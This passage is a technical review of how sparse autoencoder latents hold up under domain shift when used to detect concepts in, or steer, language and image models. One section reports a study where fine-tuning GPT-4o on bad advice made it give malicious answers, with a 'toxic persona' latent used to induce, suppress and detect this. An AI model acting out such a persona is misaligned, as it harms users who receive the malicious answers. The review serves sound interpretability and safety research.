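The linear probes were unreliable too. Probes trained on different samples of SQuAD pointed in similar directions, but their accuracy on the other data sets varied widely. Small differences in a readout can therefore greatly affect its accuracy in a new domain, even when the readout is not part of an SAE.

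Descriptions of latents can mislead users in a similar way, because researchers usually write them from examples in the old domain. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) fed activations from a model that processes images and text into SAEs trained on a text-only model. In one layer, 89 of 100 pictures of clouds activated a latent described as "terms related to cloud computing and infrastructure". Either the encoder activated the latent for the wrong meaning of "cloud", or the latent represents both meanings and its description is too narrow.

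### Shortcuts in the classifier

A classifier on top of the codes can rely on latents that only correlate with the concept in its training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) gives an example from a task of classifying whether a person or a chatbot wrote a text. A latent that mostly fires on punctuation had an AUC of 0.82, because the chatbot's texts more often ended with a period and the human texts with a space. In a domain where people end their texts with periods, a detector built on this latent would misclassify human texts as chatbot texts, even though the encoder had correctly detected the period.

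"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tested detection under domain shift on eight of its 113 classification tasks. For each of the eight, it trained one classifier on SAE codes and another directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, then tested both on 300 altered examples. Three tasks changed the language of the text. Another three altered the names of historical figures or replaced the figures with cartoon characters. The remaining two used harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. The classifiers trained on activations generally did better than those trained on SAE codes.

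Kantamneni and colleagues then tested whether shortcuts were the cause. They took three tasks on which the SAE classifier did badly, restricted it to eight latents, and had a language model rank the latents by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 for finding the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment. They also report an increase of 0.077 for recognizing politicians, but their conclusion that this task needs all eight latents only makes sense if the AUC fell. The first two improvements were much smaller than the losses from the domain shift, so irrelevant latents were probably not the main cause.

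Even by itself, the best latent for "living room" did not transfer well. Its AUC was 0.99 on the original English sentences and 0.64 on the French ones. If it never fired on sentences without the phrase, it must have fired on about 98 percent of the English sentences with the phrase but only 28 percent of the French ones. In a separate test on translations of the phrase into 15 languages, it fired most strongly on the English and not at all on the French.

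A classifier that uses only one relevant latent cannot rely on irrelevant ones, so a shortcut does not explain this failure. But the latent may represent the English words for living rooms rather than living rooms in general. If so, the encoder correctly left it inactive on French text, and only the latent's description, "mentions of living rooms", is wrong.

### Keeping the encoder and retraining the classifier

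Retraining the classifier on the new domain while leaving the encoder unchanged can show how much of a loss comes from the classifier. Gallifant and colleagues made this comparison for toxic text in several languages. They summed each latent's strength over all the tokens in a text, binarized the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and 0 otherwise, and trained a classifier on these values. Binarizing should make a detector less sensitive to changes in a latent's strength, because a latent that fires at half its usual strength is often still recorded as a 1.

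The table gives F1 scores for codes from Gemma 2 9B. The last column, calculated from the reported overlaps, shows how many of the 20 most important latents English shares with the other language.

| Test language | Classifier trained on English | Classifier trained on the test language | Difference | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.085 | About 8 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.158 | About 7 |
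| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.235 | About 4 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.264 | About 2 |

Gallifant and colleagues describe the typical loss as 15 to 20 percent, but it ranges from 9 percent for Russian to 31 percent for Chinese. The English classifier scored not far above 0.5 on Chinese, and guessing would score about 0.5 if the classes were balanced.

The encoder was the same in both columns of scores. Once the classifier had seen German examples, it reached an F1 of 0.945 on German text, so the encoder's codes still contained most of the information needed. The English classifier seems to have weighted the wrong latents for German. Scores also fell more for languages that shared fewer important latents with English. Still, retraining a classifier can compensate for an encoder's errors, just as refitting a decoder can, so these results do not show that the right latents fired.

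Translating the texts into English changed the scores by no more than 0.003 in all four languages. It should have raised them if the encoder had failed because the texts were in a foreign language. The paper's descriptions of this condition are not entirely consistent, and translation may have made some texts less toxic, but the result suggests that the losses came partly from differences between the data sets, such as their topics or what their annotators considered toxic.

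The SAE codes had no clear advantage over the model's own activations in these transfer tests. In the middle of the three layers tested, classifiers trained on SAE codes had an average F1 of 0.794, compared with 0.792 for classifiers trained on activations. The SAE classifiers also had more information, since they used every token in a text and the activation classifiers used only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on 60 of their tasks, without any domain shift. SAE classifiers that used all tokens beat the baselines 19.6 percent of the time when the baselines used only the last token, and 8.7 percent of the time when the baselines could also use all tokens.

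### Detection in images

Results for image models are also mixed. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on either SAE codes or the original activations to recognize the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet. They then tested the classifiers on four other collections of the same kinds of object: new photographs, sketches, unusually difficult photographs and artworks.

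Replacing the activations of the image model DINOv2 with SAE codes raised classification accuracy on difficult photographs from 58.2 to 61.8 percent but lowered it on artworks from 75.2 to 66.3 percent. The codes did slightly better than the activations on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the loss on artworks came with the change of domain. The activations still contained the information needed to classify artworks, since a classifier trained on them reached 75.2 percent. The drop could come from the encoder, from missing or incorrect latents, or from a classifier that weighted thousands of latents according to how they behaved on photographs.

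Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE codes generalize better than the original activations. However, across three image models and four kinds of shift, the codes did better in only 5 of 12 comparisons.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses codes to detect the shift itself. The method compares an image's code with the average code for the class the image model predicts, and treats low similarity as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. For one image model, this separated ImageNet pictures from pictures of other things with an average AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. For another model, the gap was much smaller, at 0.896 compared with 0.893.

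They also had a language model judge whether the descriptions of the most active latents fit each picture. The descriptions fit unfamiliar pictures less often, even when the pictures were altered versions of ordinary ImageNet objects, such as corrupted photographs, for which the dictionary should already have had suitable columns. Each encoder shared its weights with the decoder, so the cause cannot be encoder rows that had tilted away from their decoder columns. Interference, competition for the k places and inaccurate columns remain possible causes. The image model may also have failed to represent the object in a badly corrupted picture. A low similarity score can therefore be a reason not to rely on a detector, but it doesn't show which latents are wrong or why.

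### Finding the step that failed

A user with labeled examples from both domains can narrow down the fault by scoring the same latent in several ways. AUC suits this because it doesn't depend on the old cut-off.

| Result in the new domain | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The reading before the threshold separates the examples, but the code does not | The threshold or the encoder's bias |
| Per-sample inference separates them, but the encoder's reading does not | The encoder row |
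| Projection onto the latent's decoder column separates them, but per-sample inference does not | Absorption by another latent |
| None of these separates them, but a new probe on the activations does | The latent never stood for the concept, or its decoder column is wrong |
| Even a new probe fails | The model does not represent the concept linearly in that layer |

As with the frozen-decoder test, each comparison needs a baseline from the old domain. It also needs enough examples to show that a difference between two scores isn't due to chance.

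The latent for "living room" would be a good one to test. If French sentences about living rooms have a larger component along its decoder column than other French sentences do, the model uses much the same direction in both languages and the encoder fails to detect it. If they don't, but a new probe can still identify those sentences, the latent probably represents the English words, and a new encoder for the same dictionary would not make it respond to French.

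## Steering with decoder directions in a new domain

The simplest way to steer a model with a sparse autoencoder uses only a decoder column. If the encoder transfers worse than the decoder, this method should work better in a new domain than detection, which uses the encoder. Other steering methods also use the encoder's output, so its errors affect them too.

### Adding a direction and clamping a latent

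Let d be a latent's decoder column, scaled to length 1, and let z(x) be the strength that the encoder gives this latent on the activation x. The two common interventions are

adding: x′ = x + c·d

clamping: x′ = x + (c − z(x))·d

Adding moves every activation by the same amount, c, along d. Clamping sets the latent to strength c, which requires first measuring its current strength and then moving the activation along d by the difference. Clamping to zero, or ablation, removes the latent's contribution.

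In the earlier example, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, −0.8), and the trained encoder row gave latent 1 a false reading of 1.2 when only feature 3 was present. Ablating latent 1 subtracts 1.2d₁ from (0.6, −0.8) and leaves (−0.6, −0.8), but feature 1 was already absent, so ablation should have changed nothing. Clamping latent 1 to 2 adds only 0.8d₁, while adding 2d₁ directly gives the full amount. Clamping would also work if z came from per-sample inference, because that correctly gives latent 1 a strength of zero here.

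Per-sample inference does not help with absorption. On the token "short", the "starts with S" feature is already present at strength 1 even though its latent is silent, so clamping that latent to 2 brings the feature to 3.

Adding a decoder direction ignores how strong the feature already is. Adding 2 where the feature has strength 1 gives 3, and subtracting 1 where the feature is absent gives −1. Clamping avoids both errors if the encoder is accurate.

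Two other methods rely on the encoder as well.

| Method | New activation | What the encoder provides |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | x + c·d | Nothing |
| Clamping | x + (c − z(x))·d | The latent's current strength |
| Conditional steering | x + c·d if the latent fires, otherwise x | The decision to steer |
| Editing the code | D times the edited code, plus b_dec | The whole code |

Editing the SAE's code replaces the activation with a reconstruction, so the full reconstruction error enters the model along with the intended change. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers image models by amplifying SAE latents, and states that its method requires an SAE trained on activations representative of the target data.

 

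The paper's safeguard against harmful steering under a domain shift may also reduce the gains. As a future improvement, the paper suggests applying adaptive sparse coding, which resembles per-sample inference, before steering.

Even adding a decoder direction depends indirectly on the encoder. Users often choose a latent by looking at the text that makes it fire, and may base the coefficient c on how strongly it usually fires. An encoder error at this stage can lead them to choose the wrong column or coefficient, but it does not introduce new errors at each token.

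### What can fail without an encoder

The coefficient c may have the wrong scale in the new domain. Language models typically rescale an activation before the next component uses it, so the effect of c depends on how large it is relative to the length of x. If activations are twice as long in the new domain, the same c changes their direction by only about half as much.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports average activation lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, measured at one layer of each model. The Qwen figure is an average over the prompt. Over the generated text, the average was about 840, so a coefficient of 1,000 was 63 percent of the average length in the prompt and 119 percent in the generated text.

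Users can correct for activation scale without labels by measuring activations in the new domain. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025) steered models toward chosen topics. Normalizing by activation scale achieved at least 93 percent of the best possible gain in every model family they tested.

Rescaling cannot fix a mixed column, such as the hedged column a + 0.3b.

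Finally, later layers may respond differently to the same change. Suppose a later unit outputs max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1), where z₁ and z₂ are the strengths of two features at right angles. If feature 2 is present at strength 1, raising feature 1 from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. If feature 2 is absent, the same change has no effect, even though the column for feature 1 is correct in both cases.

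*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) analyzes this dependence on context. When c is small, adding c·d to the activation x changes an output F by about c·dᵀ∇F(x). The gradient ∇F(x) measures how sensitive the output is to each coordinate of the activation. The average gradient can differ between domains even when the model and d stay the same.

They prove that records of activations and outputs on ordinary text generally cannot determine the effect of steering. Such records show how the output changes as activations vary on that text, but steering can push an activation in a direction in which the text never moves it. Two models could produce identical records and still respond to that push in opposite ways.

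Guo and colleagues tested four model-SAE pairs. Among ablations that had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall for 91 to 97 percent, compared with 17 to 35 percent for linear probes. The probes read only the last token, so they predict no change when a latent fires only on earlier tokens. The tests did not include a new domain, but the gradient takes only one backward pass per prompt, so a user could compute it on new text before steering there.

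### Latents that change the output

A latent that responds to a concept may have little power to make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two properties separately. For each latent, they found the 20 vocabulary tokens that its decoder column promotes most when the model's final layers read it directly, a technique called the logit lens. They then computed two scores:

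- The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that appear on this list.
- The output score is the rise in the probability of the best-ranked token on the list, weighted by its rank, when they amplify the latent on the prompt "In my experience,".

In a sample of 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, those in early layers tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero, while those in late layers showed the reverse. Few latents scored high on both.

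One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The latent's decoder column may therefore represent its feature correctly, even though steering with it doesn't make the model write about that feature. A latent for hair in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

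Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. On an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. These are increases by factors of 1.9 and 1.2 over their own unfiltered run. Their main claim, a two- to threefold improvement, compares the filtered ratings with lower SAE scores from the original benchmark.

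*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) applied the same filter to three models and reported increases from 0.133 to 0.233, from 0.171 to 0.292 and from 0.142 to 0.255.

 The filtered averages leave out latents that failed the test, so they don't show how well a user could steer toward an arbitrary concept.

These results also don't test the decoder alone, because Arad and colleagues steer by editing the code. Still, the output score takes only one forward pass per latent, so a user can recompute it with a prompt from the new domain. The decoder column and the list of tokens it promotes depend only on the weights of the model and the SAE, so they don't change with the prompt. If the score falls on the new prompt, the scale, the context or the reconstruction must be responsible.

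### Labels, coefficients and geometry

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether a latent's label, based on the text that activates it most, predicts the effect of adding the latent's decoder column. They gave instruction-tuned models open-ended questions, such as what fascinates them, and practical requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup. They varied the coefficient and compared single columns with sets of three and with random directions.

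One latent in Qwen was labeled "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Adding the latent's decoder column with a coefficient of 1,000 reduced this share to zero, although the label suggests that it might increase. At 500, the model answered like a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. A similar latent in Gemma produced a clearer switch at a coefficient of −200, where the model began to speak as "we".

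If a decoder column's effect changes with the steering coefficient, a domain shift that changes the length of activations could also change the effect at a fixed coefficient. It is unclear how common such switches in effect are. A preregistered screen of 50 latents in Qwen found no others, but the generated text was already degenerating at the coefficients where they would appear.

Decoder directions can have effects that random directions rarely have. Subtracting any one of three related decoder columns from Qwen's activations at a coefficient of 500 left recipes and car instructions intact, but subtracting all three replaced much of the content with placeholders. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount.

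Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict how large a coefficient each latent needs. They selected latents related to refusal and added each one's decoder column with coefficients of up to 20 on 100 safety-related prompts. For each latent, they recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared this coefficient with the column's neighbor density, which is its average cosine similarity to the 50 nearest columns.

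Columns with closer neighbors generally needed smaller coefficients. The rank correlation between density and the required coefficient was −0.29 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and −0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest correlation was −0.27, using similarity to the nearest column. Across conditions, geometry separated easy from hard latents with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.82, but it hardly predicted the actual coefficients.

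Khan and colleagues suggest that adding a column also strengthens its neighbors, so less steering is needed if those neighbors also promote refusal. In a new domain, the neighbors may no longer help, and the decoder's geometry cannot show this because it does not depend on the text. Having many close neighbors may also be a sign that columns are mixed, since mixing makes columns more similar. Khan and colleagues left side effects to future work, so a column that needs little steering to promote refusal may still have unwanted effects.

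### Reusing columns after fine-tuning

The most direct evidence that decoder columns can transfer comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They studied why fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in one area, such as car maintenance, makes the model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents on the GPT-4o base model, using documents from its pretraining data. They then applied the SAE to chat conversations with the post-trained GPT-4o and with versions of it fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code, so both the text and the model differed from those used to train the SAE.

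To find relevant latents, they used the encoder to compare activations before and after fine-tuning and took the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the model with each latent's decoder column, scaled to 0.4 times the typical activation length, and kept the 40 latents with the strongest effect on misalignment. For these, they tested strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest one that left at most 10 percent of answers incoherent. This gave a final set of ten latents.

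Adding these decoder columns made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting them reduced such answers in the fine-tuned models. The column with the strongest effect belonged to a "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining text, this latent fired most on quotes from morally questionable characters, and steering the chat model with its column produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. So the column seems to have kept its meaning despite the change of model and text.

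Wang and colleagues chose the ten latents because they worked in the new models, so the result does not show how often an ordinary decoder column transfers. The fine-tuning was also brief, and they expected the model's representations to stay similar.

The encoder worked in the new setting too. Among the models examined, the average strength of the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its peak strength also distinguished prompts that ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona from harmless prompts, with an AUC of 0.96. This one latent transferred well for both steering and detection, so it gives no sign that the decoder had an advantage.

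Two of the three SAEs that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used were also trained on base models, although the models they steered were instruction-tuned. Subtracting the main latent for the style of each model's self-descriptions cut the frequency of that style to 9–40 percent of its usual level, depending on the model.

### Reusing columns across languages and questions

Studies of steering across languages give mixed results. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing a single well-chosen latent made the model answer in the target language (French, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese) in up to 90 percent of cases.

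*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tested steering in 32 languages on an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with the difference between the average activations for the target language and for other languages scored above 90 percent in 19 languages. Steering with the same kind of difference between SAE codes averaged 42.3 percent.

The reconstruction error explains how the SAE version can lose information. If e is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, then

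difference in mean activations = D × (difference in mean codes) + difference in mean e

The SAE version keeps only the first term on the right. It loses any part of the language difference that lies in e, either because the dictionary has no column for that part or because the encoder failed to activate the column. *CLaS-Bench* suggests reconstruction error or poor coverage of some languages as possible causes. Recomputing the codes by per-sample inference would help separate the encoder's contribution to the loss from the dictionary's.

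Training SAEs on more languages seems to improve steering. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared English-only and multilingual SAEs with the same architecture, each trained on 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia. On Gemma 2 9B, the multilingual SAEs gave better control of the output language and better translations and summaries. The gains on Llama-3.1-8B were smaller. Both the encoder and the decoder differed between the SAEs, and the steering vectors came from average codes, so the comparison cannot isolate the decoder's effect.

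A model may share directions across languages. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) estimated directions for metaphor and other figurative language in one language and used them to steer generation in another. Such results are about the model's own directions, which an SAE's decoder columns may or may not match.

An experiment on question answering comes closer to testing fixed decoder columns in two settings. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered models to answer from a supplied passage when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the selected latents were less effective on the NQ-Swap data set than on the Macnoise data set.

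Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the quality of the SAE. However, they steered by adding decoder columns, so encoder errors during steering cannot explain the drop. The columns may mix features in a way that matters more on NQ-Swap, or the later layers may respond differently to its passages. An older SAE method scored higher on NQ-Swap than on Macnoise with the two other models they tested, so NQ-Swap is not simply harder.

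### Directions that detect and directions that control

Detection can succeed where steering fails, even without a domain shift. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated invented from real entities with an AUC of 1, but the model still made up an answer about 70 percent of the time.

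Galeone and colleagues compared two directions that detect invented entities with one that makes the model refuse to answer. None of the three came from an SAE. They built the refusal direction and one detection direction from the rows of the model's output matrix for words that typically open each kind of answer. The cosine between these two was 0.12. The other detection direction was the difference between the average activations for invented and real entities, and its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06. Two unrelated directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

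Adding the difference between average activations made the model refuse less often. Haufe and colleagues would call this direction a pattern, like a decoder column, rather than a filter, like an encoder row, so using a filter to steer does not fully explain the failure. Representing an entity as unknown and refusing to answer seem to be separate features, so adding even an accurate direction for unknown entities may not make the model refuse.

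The same paper also tested one latent from a Gemma Scope SAE. It fired on 88 percent of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change the number of refusals. A user who judged this latent by its detection score would greatly overestimate how well it steers the model.

Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine between directions describes the gap between detecting a behavior and controlling it, but does not predict which behaviors a user can steer. When the behavior was the format of the model's output, a single direction both detected and controlled it, but a second direction, built from activations, was nearly perpendicular to the first.

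Their comparison of Gemma before and after instruction tuning offers some support for stable directions. The cosine between the two directions from the output matrix was 0.12 in both versions. But along the detection direction, real entities scored about 23 higher than invented ones before tuning, while invented entities scored about 50 higher afterward. A detector calibrated on the base model would have given wrong answers after tuning, even though the angle between the two output directions had barely changed. These output directions come from the end of the network, so the result may not hold for an SAE's decoder columns in the middle layers.

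### Comparing steering with detection

Showing that steering degrades less than detection requires testing both on the same latents under the same domain shift. We know of no such study, though one may exist. Wang and colleagues' work on the toxic persona latent comes closest, but they did not measure the latent's steering and detection in the old setting for comparison.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) measured both how each latent of a driving model responded to image edits and how steering with the same latents changed braking. The edits added a stop sign or a pedestrian, or turned a green light red. Latents that responded more to the edits tended to increase braking more when used for steering, but the comparison did not include a domain shift.

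A suitable experiment could work as follows:

1. Choose latents that both detect and steer well in the old domain, and fix c as a share of the typical activation length.
2. In both domains, measure detection with the encoder's reading and with per-sample inference.
3. In both domains, steer by adding and by clamping, and run the clamping test once with the encoder's reading and once with the solver's.
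4. Repeat the tests with random directions as a lower reference point, and with a new probe and a new steering direction fitted in each domain as an upper one.

The reference points matter because detection uses labels and steering uses ratings of behavior, so a drop of 10 points does not mean the same thing for both. In an invented example, a latent's AUC falls from 0.95 in the old domain to 0.80 in the new one, while its steering success falls from 40 to 20 percent. A new probe reaches 0.99 in the old domain and 0.90 in the new one, and a new steering direction reaches 50 and 25 percent. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and random directions succeed 5 percent of the time. As a share of the achievable gain over these baselines, detection falls from 92 to 75 percent and steering only from 78 to 75 percent, even though steering's raw score fell by more.

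The ratings also need a good measure of coherence. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that standard checks for repetition and length detected no degeneration in some steered text whose vocabulary was only a third as diverse as usual. An evaluation that relies on such checks could count broken text as successful steering, and might do so more often in one domain than in the other.

If the encoder is the main problem, clamping with the encoder's reading should lose more of its effect in the new domain than adding the decoder direction does, and clamping with the solver's reading should recover most of the difference. If adding loses just as much, the problem must be in the decoder column, the scale or the later layers. Refitting c would test the scale, and comparing gradients between the domains would test the later layers.
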